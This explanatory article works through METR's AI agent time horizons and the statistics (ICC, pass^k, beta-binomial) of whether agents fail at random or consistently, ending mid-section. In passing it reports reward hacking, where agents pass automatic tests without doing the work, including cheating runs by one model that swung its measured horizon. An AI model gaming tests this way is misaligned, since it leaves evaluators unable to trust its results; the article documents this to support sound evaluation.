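# Do AI agents fail at random or on the same tasks every time? What the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons means for retries, task screening and human review

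## What does the gap between an agent's 50% and 80% time horizons mean?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep going until it submits an answer. A time horizon measures what an agent can do by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes two figures for each agent. The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed 80% of the time.

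*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It concluded that models which sometimes succeed on difficult tasks cannot reliably do tasks of moderate length. This could mean that an agent is erratic, succeeding at a task on one attempt and failing at the same task on the next. Or the agent may get the same result on a given task nearly every time, and some tasks of moderate length are beyond its ability. The difference matters when a job fails, because retrying is a good idea in the first case and a waste of money in the second.

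### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts from a suite of tasks, each with fixed instructions, a fixed computing environment and a fixed test of success. The original suite had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a larger version, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems (METR, 2026). Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. In one task of just under an hour, the solver writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the solver has to make a tool for testing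 trading strategies run thirty times as fast.

METR then gives each task a human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do it. For most tasks, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and times them. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. Where METR has no usable attempt, a researcher estimates the time, as happened for 21 tasks in the original suite. The people METR times are new to the project they work on. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and it might take someone who knows the project much less.

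METR's fit treats these human times as exact, though they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation and found that the confidence intervals on the horizons widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts as well raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplied every human time by the same factor would scale the 50% and 80% horizons equally and leave their ratio unchanged, so only errors that differ from task to task can affect the gap.

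The agent then attempts each task several times. Each attempt, called a run, starts afresh and is scored as a success or failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a success threshold that represents human performance. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per agent on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, now describes six, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the agent passes the automatic test without doing the work.

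Finally METR fits a curve to the results, separately for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time of a task and p is the chance of success that the model predicts for it. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. METR fits two numbers for each agent, h and β. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The second, β, is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The result is the agent's success curve, its average chance of success plotted against human time. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family so that large families don't dominate the fit.

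### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

To get the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t. If σ(x) = 0.8, then 1 + e^(−x) = 1.25, so e^(−x) = 1/4 and x = log 4. Hence

β(log h − log t) = log 4

log t = log h − (log 4)/β

t = h(1/4)^(1/β)

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), where β is the slope. The ratio depends only on the slope, so explaining the gap requires explaining the slope. A slope of 1 gives a factor of 4 and a slope of about 0.77 gives a factor of 6, which covers the range that Kwa and colleagues reported.

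Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows a wider gap. In December 2025, on the older task suite, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio is 10.7, so β = log 4 / log 10.7, or about 0.58. The 95% confidence interval on the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is a reason not to read much into the second digit of any figure here. METR had measured OpenAI's GPT-5 that August, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of about 5.5. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon roughly doubled while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes.

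For Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model added in February 2026, METR gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. It lists a noise-corrected 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, 9% higher than the uncorrected one, which is therefore about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% horizon is again about ten times the 80% horizon, with β near 0.6. Until March 2026, METR's fit mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons. That penalty can hardly be the main reason for the tenfold gap, because the gap appears both in the Opus 4.5 figures, which predate the correction, and in the Opus 4.6 figures, which came after it.

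The measurements are harder to use for models beyond Opus 4.6. METR added GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April 2026 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, when it also warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on the current suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on whether it scored the runs in which the model cheated as failures, left them out or scored them as successes. It did not endorse any of the three figures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported a further round of METR's evaluations in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*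 (2026), METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite.

### Why the 80% figure is not a second measurement, and why there is no 99% figure

METR fits h and β to all of the tasks at once and calculates every other horizon from those two numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement made on the shorter tasks where the agent mostly succeeds. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), and the 20% horizon is h multiplied by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, the 20% horizon is nearly 52 hours, although no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

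This means an agent can get better at tasks around its 20% horizon and end up with a lower 80% horizon, as one of the original paper's main authors pointed out for METR in January 2026. The new successes on long tasks raise the right-hand end of the curve, which makes the whole curve shallower. The point where it crosses 80% then moves left, even though the agent does exactly as well on short tasks as before.

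Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The fitted curve is the one that makes the observed results most probable, so a failure is penalized about ten times as heavily where the curve predicted 99.9% success as where it predicted 50%. The first adds log 0.001, or about −6.9, to the log-likelihood, and the second adds log 0.5, or about −0.7. Agents occasionally fail tasks that ought to be trivial, and a shallower slope reduces the penalty for those failures. To see how much this matters, METR altered the Opus 4.6 data so that every run on a task under 15 minutes was a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Part of the gap therefore depends on how the curve fits a handful of surprising failures, and METR's own alternative curves raise the 80%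 horizon of recent models by up to 100%.

The same METR author describes the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought", a check that the trend did not depend on the choice of 50%, and would prefer a more flexible curve if the suite had enough tasks to support one. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same trend at both levels, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

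Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fit a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. An agent's success rate should then be roughly level across that range, so the point where it crosses 80% depends on small differences in the data. The 80% time horizons of Opus 4.5 (27 minutes) and GPT-5 (25 minutes) both fall in that range.

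The formula can also produce a 99% horizon, h(1/99)^(1/β), which for Opus 4.5 is just under seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, more because of the tasks than because of the curve. It estimates that measuring a 99% success rate would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time. An agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of those 300, and the entire suite has fewer than 300 tasks. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. A few bad tasks have little effect on a 50% horizon, but they would largely determine a 99% horizon. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

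### One curve, two readings

The formula gives every task of the same human time the same chance of success, but in reality the chance may differ between such tasks. From here on, p means the per-task success probability, which is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent attempted one particular task very many times.

If failures are random, an agent has about the same chance of success on every task that takes humans a given time. That chance is about 50% on each task at the 50% horizon and about 80% on each task at the 80% horizon. The slope then describes how fast this chance falls as tasks get longer.

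On the fixed reading, p is 1 or 0 for every task, and the success curve shows the share of tasks the agent can do. This reading fits the logistic formula equally well. Suppose that each task has an effective length for the agent, and that the agent always succeeds when this length is below h and always fails when it is above. Write the effective length as t·e^ε, where t is the task's human time and ε is the mismatch between difficulty for people and difficulty for the agent. If ε varies across tasks according to a logistic distribution centred on zero with scale 1/β, then the share of tasks of human time t that the agent can do is the probability that ε is below log h − log t. That probability is σ(β(log h − log t)), which is METR's formula. On this reading, a shallow slope means that human time only loosely predicts difficulty for the agent. Kwa and colleagues observed that tasks with the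 same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. This counts against the purest form of the random reading, though it does not show that p is 0 or 1 for any task.

Three imaginary populations of tasks illustrate the difference. Every task in them takes a human as long as the agent's 50% horizon. In the "all random" population, every task has p = 0.5. In the "all fixed" population, half the tasks have p = 1 and half have p = 0. In the "mixed" population, a third of the tasks have p = 1, a third have p = 0 and a third have p = 0.5, which is roughly the split METR has described for GPT-5.

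| Population | Share with p = 1 | Share with p = 0.5 | Share with p = 0 | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All fixed | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Mixed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.5 |

An agent given one run at a task drawn at random from any of these populations will succeed half the time. A 50% success rate is therefore no evidence for one population over another, however precisely it is measured.

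One might hope that METR's fit does better, since it starts from several runs of each task. It does not, and the reason is in the quantity that the fit maximises. If S is the share of runs that succeeded on a task, that task contributes S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p), multiplied by its weight, where p is again the curve's prediction. Take two tasks with the same human time and the same weight. The prediction is the same for both, so together they contribute

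(S₁ + S₂) log p + (2 − S₁ − S₂) log(1 − p)

and only the sum S₁ + S₂ matters. If the agent makes eight runs at each and succeeds four times on both, the sum is 1. If it succeeds eight times on one and never on the other, the sum is also 1, and the fit returns the same h, the same β and the same 80% horizon.

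## How can random failure be separated from consistent failure?

METR's fit discards the information that distinguishes random failure from consistent failure. Analysts can recover it by keeping the runs grouped by task and estimating how much of the variation in outcomes is between tasks and how much is between runs of the same task.

### Splitting the variance

Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Pick a task at random and run the agent on it once. If m is the average of p across tasks, the outcome is 1 with probability m, and its variance is m(1 − m) for any population of tasks with that average. This variance splits into two parts, where E[ ] means an average over tasks:

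m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The within-task part, E[p(1 − p)], measures run-to-run randomness. It is zero if every p is 0 or 1, and largest if every p is 0.5. The between-task part, Var(p), measures task heterogeneity and is zero if every task has the same p. The identity holds because the within-task part equals m − E[p²] and the between-task part equals E[p²] − m², so E[p²] cancels in the sum. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these parts prediction variance and data variance, respectively.

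The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-task share of the total:

ICC = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

In the mixed population from the previous section, E[p²] is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 0 = 5/12. Subtracting m² = 1/4 leaves a between-task variance of 1/6, and dividing by the total variance of 1/4 gives an ICC of 2/3.

| Population | m | E[p²] | Within tasks | Between tasks | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
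| All random | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| All fixed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Mixed | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied the ICC, which is used in psychology and medicine, to AI agents. They describe values of 0.75 and above as good reliability. Reliability here means only that repeating the test would give much the same results, so an agent that fails the same half of its tasks every time has an ICC of 1.

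### Double successes, pass@k and pass^k

Two independent runs of a task both succeed with probability p², so E[p²] is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds both times. That share is 25% for the all-random agent, about 42% for the mixed agent and 50% for the all-fixed agent. The three can't be told apart by their average success rate, which is 50% for each. One run per task therefore can't be used to estimate the ICC, however many tasks there are.

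Two standard measures extend this to k runs. For a single task, pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The rate of double success is pass^2 averaged over tasks.

Nobody knows p exactly, so these have to come from data. If a task has c successes in n runs, the obvious estimate of pass^k is (c/n)^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why this comes out too high on average. The function p^k curves upward, so an overestimate of p raises the answer by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The unbiased estimators instead look at every possible set of k runs out of the n:

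pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose the agent succeeds on four of six runs. There are 15 pairs of runs, and both runs succeeded in 6 of them, so the estimate of pass^2 is 6/15, or 0.40. Squaring the success rate would give 0.44. Both runs failed in one pair, so the estimate of pass@2 is 14/15, or 0.93. Neither estimate can be calculated when k is larger than n, so six runs give no direct estimate of pass^10.

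You also have to estimate pass^k for each task before averaging. Squaring the average success rate of the mixed population gives 25%, well below the true 42%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes using the gap between pass^k and the kth power of the average rate as a warning that runs are not independent, with a shared prompt template, shared cached data or task difficulty as possible causes. For k = 2 the gap is exactly Var(p), so it appears whenever some tasks are harder than others, even if the runs of each task are independent. A large gap is therefore at least as much a sign that tasks differ in difficulty as a sign of faulty runs.

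### The beta-binomial model

It often helps to describe the whole spread of p across tasks with a simple curve. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. The beta-binomial model assumes that each task's p comes from this distribution and that the runs of that task then succeed independently with probability p. The mean is m = a/(a + b), and the variance of p is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Dividing by m(1 − m) gives

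ICC = 1/(a + b + 1)

When a and b are large, nearly all tasks have a p close to the mean, which fits the random reading. When both are close to zero, nearly all tasks have a p close to 0 or 1, which fits the fixed reading. When a = b = 1, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the ICC is 1/3.

The beta-binomial model also gives pass^k for any k, by multiplying the k fractions (a + j)/(a + b + j) for j = 0, 1, ..., k − 1. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tried this on 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Each attempt was a single answer to a prompt, not an agent working through a task. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its runs, and the fit gave a = 0.17 and b = 0.11, so its ICC was 0.78. If every problem had the same p, GPT-4.1 would be expected to pass all five runs on 0.596^5, or 7.5%, of the problems.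 The beta-binomial formula predicts about 50%, and GPT-4.1 actually did so on 47.5%.

Zhou and colleagues fitted a and b to those same runs, so the agreement shows that the beta shape suits the data but is little evidence that it can forecast. They also fitted the shape to each model's results on half of the problems and predicted the model's share of five-out-of-five successes on the other half. The average error was 7.9 percentage points. Assuming that both halves had the same share was as accurate, with an error of 7.7 points, because most of the error came from how the problems were split.

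A beta distribution also has no tasks at exactly p = 0 or p = 1, which matters for long runs of attempts. With a = b = 0.25, it has the same mean (1/2), ICC (2/3), pass^2 and pass^3 as the mixed population, so three runs per task could not distinguish the two. At k = 10, however, pass^k is 33.4% for the mixed population and 27.6% for the beta distribution. A long series of retries would also gain different amounts, because only the mixed population includes tasks the agent can never complete.

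### What six runs can show about one task

Studies usually run each task only a few times. METR runs each one about six times. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, collected 23,392 runs, but these covered 396 tasks, ten models and two kinds of agent software, so each combination was run only about three times.

Six runs are too few to reliably sort tasks into those the agent always does, those it never does and those it sometimes does. A task on which the agent has a 90% chance of success will show six successes in six runs 53% of the time (0.9^6 = 0.53). Zero successes in six runs are compatible with a chance of success of up to 39% at 95% confidence, because an agent with a 39% chance fails six times in a row about 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a success. The usual formula for the standard error hides this uncertainty because, as Milletarì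 and Kundu point out, it gives an error of zero for any task with no successes or no failures, although such a record does not establish that the chance of success is exactly 0 or 1.

Counts of tasks that "always" or "never" succeed therefore overstate consistency, and they overstate it more when there are fewer runs. In the population with a = b = 1, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no task is certain to succeed or fail. The number of successes in n runs is then equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, so a share 2/(n + 1) of the tasks gives the same result every time. That is half of the tasks with three runs, 29% with six and 3% with 64, although the agent is the same in each case and its ICC is always 1/3.

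Fitting the beta-binomial model removes most of this distortion, because the model allows for lucky and unlucky streaks. The fit finds the a and b that make the observed counts of successes most probable. If the counts are spread evenly from 0 to n, it recovers a = b = 1 and an ICC of 1/3, whether there are three runs or 64. Unanimous results then count as evidence of consistency only to the extent that they are more common than chance would produce. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data were unanimous, but a success curve with independent runs already predicts about 60%.

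The fitted model also improves the estimate for each task. After c successes in n runs, the expected value of p is (a + c)/(a + b + n). With a = b = 1, a task with no successes in six runs has an expected p of 1/8, or 12.5%. With a = b = 0.25, the same six failures give 0.25/6.5, or about 4%. The second estimate is lower because the agent's other tasks are mostly all-or-nothing, which makes six straight failures stronger evidence that it can't do this one.

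### Estimating the ICC without a model

Zhou and colleagues correct for small samples without assuming any shape for the distribution of p. They use each task's observed success rate, s = c/n. They estimate the within-task variance, W, as the average over tasks of s(1 − s) × n/(n − 1), where the factor n/(n − 1) is needed because a small sample understates the variance. They estimate the between-task variance as the variance of s across tasks minus W/n, because observed success rates differ by luck even between tasks with the same p.

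Leaving out the subtraction can produce a positive ICC even when all tasks are equally hard. Suppose every task has p = 0.5 and gets two runs. A quarter of the tasks will have s = 0, half will have s = 0.5 and a quarter will have s = 1, so the variance of s is 0.125. The within-task variance is 0.25. Without the subtraction, the ICC is 0.125/(0.125 + 0.25), or 1/3. Subtracting 0.25/2 from 0.125 gives the correct between-task variance of 0.

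Mustahsan and colleagues use the uncorrected formula. They ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools, and recalculated the ICC with fewer runs. For GPT-5 on the hardest questions, the ICC was 0.686 with two runs and 0.629 with 64. The missing subtraction is enough to explain this fall, which they attribute to regression to the mean. Applying the uncorrected formula for two runs to the variances implied by the 64-run figure also gives 0.686. The match is looser for GPT-4o, for which the same calculation gives 0.48 and they report 0.43. The correction matters with the six runs METR uses, but makes little difference with 64.

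### More tasks or more runs?

Suppose an evaluator wants the agent's average success rate on tasks of some kind and can afford a fixed number of runs, B. With N tasks and n runs of each, so that B = Nn, the variance of the measured average is

Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/B

Only the between-task term depends on how the evaluator divides the budget of runs, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The best plan is therefore to run as many tasks as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

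This treats new tasks as free, which they are not. METR has to build each one and usually pay people to attempt it. Zhou and colleagues add a cost for each task and find the number of runs per task that gives the most precise average for the money. In terms of the ICC, their result is

n = √( (1 − ICC)/ICC × cost of a task / cost of a run )

At an ICC of 2/3, six runs per task is best if a new task costs as much as 72 runs. Repeating a task helps less the more consistent the agent is.

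Estimating the ICC requires at least two runs of each task, but not many more. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from two runs on half of their problems and compared it with the ICC on the other half, the average error was about 0.10. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08. A few runs on many tasks can therefore show that an agent's failures are mostly consistent, but not that any particular failure is. An evaluator who needs to know whether the agent can ever do one specific job has to run that job dozens of times.

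Extra runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 for the average success rate, but the correct figure for tasks in general was 0.073. This mistake understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × ICC, where n is the number of runs per task, so it is worst for consistent agents. For the average success rate on those 20 tasks alone, 0.025 is slightly too large, because differences between tasks no longer add uncertainty. Close variants of one problem aren't independent either, which is a reason to count METR's 80 or so task families rather than its 228 tasks when judging how much independent evidence the suite provides.

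### When runs share more than the task

All these calculations assume that the runs of a task are independent once p is fixed. Shared infrastructure can break this assumption. If a provider stores a model's response and returns it again for an identical request, six runs are one run counted six times. If all six runs of a task happen during an outage and fail, the task looks impossible. In both cases the within-task variance is too low and the ICC is too high.

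Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of every problem to the provider in one batch, then checked whether batching had affected the results. Under their main prompt, the success rate was between 59.5% and 60.3% for each of the five positions in the batch. On problems with mixed results, neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, so there was no sign that neighbours influenced each other. However, these checks could not detect a change in the service over several hours, or a stored answer returned all five times. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the runs of different problems. For agents, spreading the runs of each task over several days and starting each run from a clean environment would also help.

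Settings are a subtler case because it is reasonable to hold them constant. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that repetition averages out random differences between runs but does not remove the effect of a fixed choice, such as the model, the scoring method or the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is). *Brittlebench* (2026) adds prompt wording as a third source of variance, in addition to the task and the run.

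An agent's settings can have a large effect on its scores. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks and varied the information provided, the reasoning method, how strongly the prompt asked agents to check their work, the time limit and the model. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. The other 46% came from changing the configuration, so an evaluator who tests only one would miss it. If an agent fails because its instructions leave out how to load a file, it may fail on every run, and the task will count as a consistent failure even though one more sentence in the prompt would fix it. A p of zero therefore applies to a task under a particular set-up, and p may be different under another.

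### Why the ICC depends on the tasks

The ICC depends on the set of tasks as well as the agent, so even a perfect estimate of it can mislead. If the random reading is exactly right for an agent, p depends only on human time. On tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, every p is then 0.5 and the ICC is 0. In a broader set, a third of the tasks might be at that horizon, a third very short with p = 0.95, and a third very long with p = 0.05. The average success rate is still 0.5, but E[p²] rises from 0.25 to 0.385 and the ICC rises from 0 to 0.54, even though the agent is no more consistent than before.

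METR's suite runs from steps of a few seconds to tasks of 30 hours. An ICC for the entire suite would be high whether failures are random or consistent, in large part because long tasks are harder than short ones. Telling the two apart requires comparing tasks that take humans about the same time.

One option is to calculate the ICC separately within narrow bands of human time, and another is to include human time in the model. Nguyen and Fithian do the latter with a beta-binomial in which the average p depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, and a single parameter describes how strongly runs of the same task still agree after accounting for both. This parameter differs from the ICC for tasks of equal length and will generally be lower, because the model infers a task's difficulty partly from how every agent did on it. If all agents fail a one-hour task, the model mostly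 treats the task as difficult, and only the remaining agreement counts towards the parameter.

Narrow bands avoid this problem but leave few tasks in each. With 99 problems and five runs of each, the 95% confidence interval on GPT-4.1's ICC of 0.78 ran from 0.68 to 0.86. Such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a band of 20 tasks would give an interval about 0.4 wide. METR has only five tasks longer than 16 hours.

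## What have repeated runs of the same task found?

METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This range includes GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The tasks are close enough in length that length explains little of the difference in results, so they allow a direct test of whether GPT-5 fails at random or on the same tasks every time.

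GPT-5's repeated runs of the same task agree far more often than they would if it failed at random. Its 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope of about 0.81, which gives it a 58% chance of success on a 90-minute task and a 44% chance on a three-hour one. If chances in that range applied to every task between those lengths, six runs would all have the same result on only 3% to 5% of the tasks. The actual share was about two thirds. METR usually makes six runs per task but does not say how many it used for this figure. Even with three runs, chance would produce identical results on only about a quarter of the tasks.

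Task outcomes aren't completely fixed either, because about a third of tasks had mixed results. Some of the identical results were probably also due to chance. Assuming six runs per task and an average success rate of one half, a beta-binomial model gives identical results on two thirds of tasks when a and b are both about 0.21, which corresponds to an intraclass correlation (ICC) of about 0.70. The thirds are round figures and METR gives no count of tasks, so the second digit of the ICC means little.

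Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of run sets across METR's 228 tasks and 26 models were unanimous, meaning that the model succeeded every time or failed every time. This is a higher figure but weaker evidence, because many of those sets pair a model with a task so long or so short for it that the runs would probably agree even if they were independent. The share of mixed sets is more informative. It was 17%, while the success curve predicts about 40% for independent runs. That prediction assumes the fitted curve is exactly right, and the comparison doesn't show whether an unexpectedly hard task is hard for every model or only for one.

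### Do tasks that never succeed stay that way?

Rerunning a whole group of failed tasks is a good test of the group, even though a streak of failures on one task reveals little about that task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, by Nguyen Minh Thang (2026), provides the data for such a test. (Fithian's co-author is a different Nguyen.) The agent uses Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card. In each task, it tries to fix an issue in a public Python project, and a run succeeds if the patch passes hidden tests. The agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35.

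Its average success rate was 19.5%. If it had had the same chance on every task, it would have failed all eight runs on about 23 tasks and succeeded in all eight on none. Nguyen calculates that variation within tasks accounts for 34% of the variance that a single common success rate would imply. The other 66% lies between tasks, so the ICC is 0.66. A beta-binomial distribution with this average and ICC has parameters a = 0.10 and b = 0.41. It predicts 84 tasks never solved, 10 always solved and 34 mixed. These predictions match the observed counts almost exactly, though the ICC comes from the same runs.

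In a stricter test, Nguyen ran two modified versions of the agent four times each on the same 128 tasks. One version edited files differently, and the other had an extra sub-agent. On the 83 tasks that the original agent never solved, the modified versions succeeded in 10 of 664 runs, spread over seven tasks.

Nguyen warns that an agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time, but the 83 tasks can't all have a chance that high. If each had a success probability (p) of 0.1, about 66 of the 664 runs would have succeeded. The beta-binomial model fits much better. It gives a task with eight failures an expected p of 1.2%, or about eight successes in 664 runs. So for this agent, most of the tasks it never solved have a p close to zero, and a few have a small chance of success. The modified versions were not exact repeats of the original, but neither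 passed Nguyen's test for an improvement.

Shared faults, such as an outage during all the runs of a task, probably don't explain these results. The original agent ran each task eight times, in two separate sessions of four runs. Its number of successes was the same in both sessions for 99 of the 128 tasks, and the correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.92. Nguyen also ran the agent nine times on each of another 24 tasks, partly on a local workstation and partly on hosted machines with different hardware. The agent never solved 18 of the 24 tasks.

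The tasks have no human completion times, which weakens this evidence. Some of the 83 may simply be long, so the ICC of 0.66 doesn't show that failures would repeat among tasks of equal length. Success rates ranged from 7% to 34% across the larger software projects. AI agents also built the test software and wrote the analysis, and other AI agents checked it. Nguyen has published the result of every run, so anyone can recount them.

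### Hard tasks can fail without failing consistently

A large share of tasks with no successes does not always mean that agents fail consistently. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 107 problems in operations research, which covers jobs like routing vehicles and scheduling staff. For each problem, agents had 45 minutes to study the data files and write a program that produces a plan. A hidden checker then tested whether the plan obeyed every rule and was good enough, so a valid plan could still fail.

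They ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on all 107 problems. It solved 47 at least once (a pass@3 of 44%) and 14 every time (a pass^3 of 13%). It never solved 60, and its results were mixed on 33. Its average success rate was 27%, and if every problem had that chance of being solved on each run, about 63 would have had mixed results. With the small-sample correction from Zhou and colleagues, the ICC is 0.48, lower than for the small coding agent.

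Li and colleagues had sorted the problems by difficulty while building them. The ICCs in this table follow from their counts.

| Difficulty | Problems | Never solved | Mixed | Always solved | Average success | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 14 | 11 | 7 | 39.6% | 0.52 |
| Medium | 41 | 23 | 12 | 6 | 28.5% | 0.52 |
| Hard | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 | 13.7% | 0.17 |

On the easy and medium problems, differences between problems account for about half of the variance. On the hard problems, the successes look almost random. The agent's 14 successes were spread over 11 of the 34 problems. If it had the same 13.7% chance of success on every problem, we would expect 22 to be never solved, 12 solved only some of the time and none always solved. The actual numbers were very close, at 23, 10 and 1. Most hard problems had no successes, but an agent with a 14% chance of success would fail three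 times in a row nearly two thirds of the time.

Three runs of 34 problems are too little data to show whether agents fail on the same problems each time, and the true ICC could easily be 0 or 0.4 rather than the estimated 0.17. Li and colleagues also chose one of the three runs because its overall scores were close to their main results. That choice may make the total scores look steadier than they are, though it should have less effect on whether the runs succeed on the same problems.

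Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question 64 times, which gives firmer figures. GAIA divides its 165 questions into three levels by how many steps and tools they need. With web search, GPT-5 had ICCs of 0.77, 0.75 and 0.63 from the easiest level to the hardest, and GPT-4o had 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30. The lowest ICC again coincided with a very low success rate, as GPT-4o answered the hardest questions correctly in only 6.6% of attempts.

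Most of Mustahsan and colleagues' other ICC values fall between 0.6 and 0.8. On 50 GAIA questions, seven models from five developers ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. On 50 FRAMES questions, which require combining facts from several documents, eight set-ups ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. These samples mix easy and hard questions, which raises the ICC. The scoring may raise it further, because the researchers stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong. A question that always takes longer is therefore a consistent failure, even if the model might have answered it correctly with more time.

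### Why did Princeton researchers find inconsistency?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They concluded that outcome consistency, meaning whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task, "remains low across all models". They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

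Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency from five runs with identical prompts, so changes in wording don't explain why outcomes varied between runs. They scored sensitivity to wording separately, by comparing the success rate on five paraphrases of each task with the rate on the original wording, and found that many models were sensitive to paraphrasing. They also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which should have made runs more alike.

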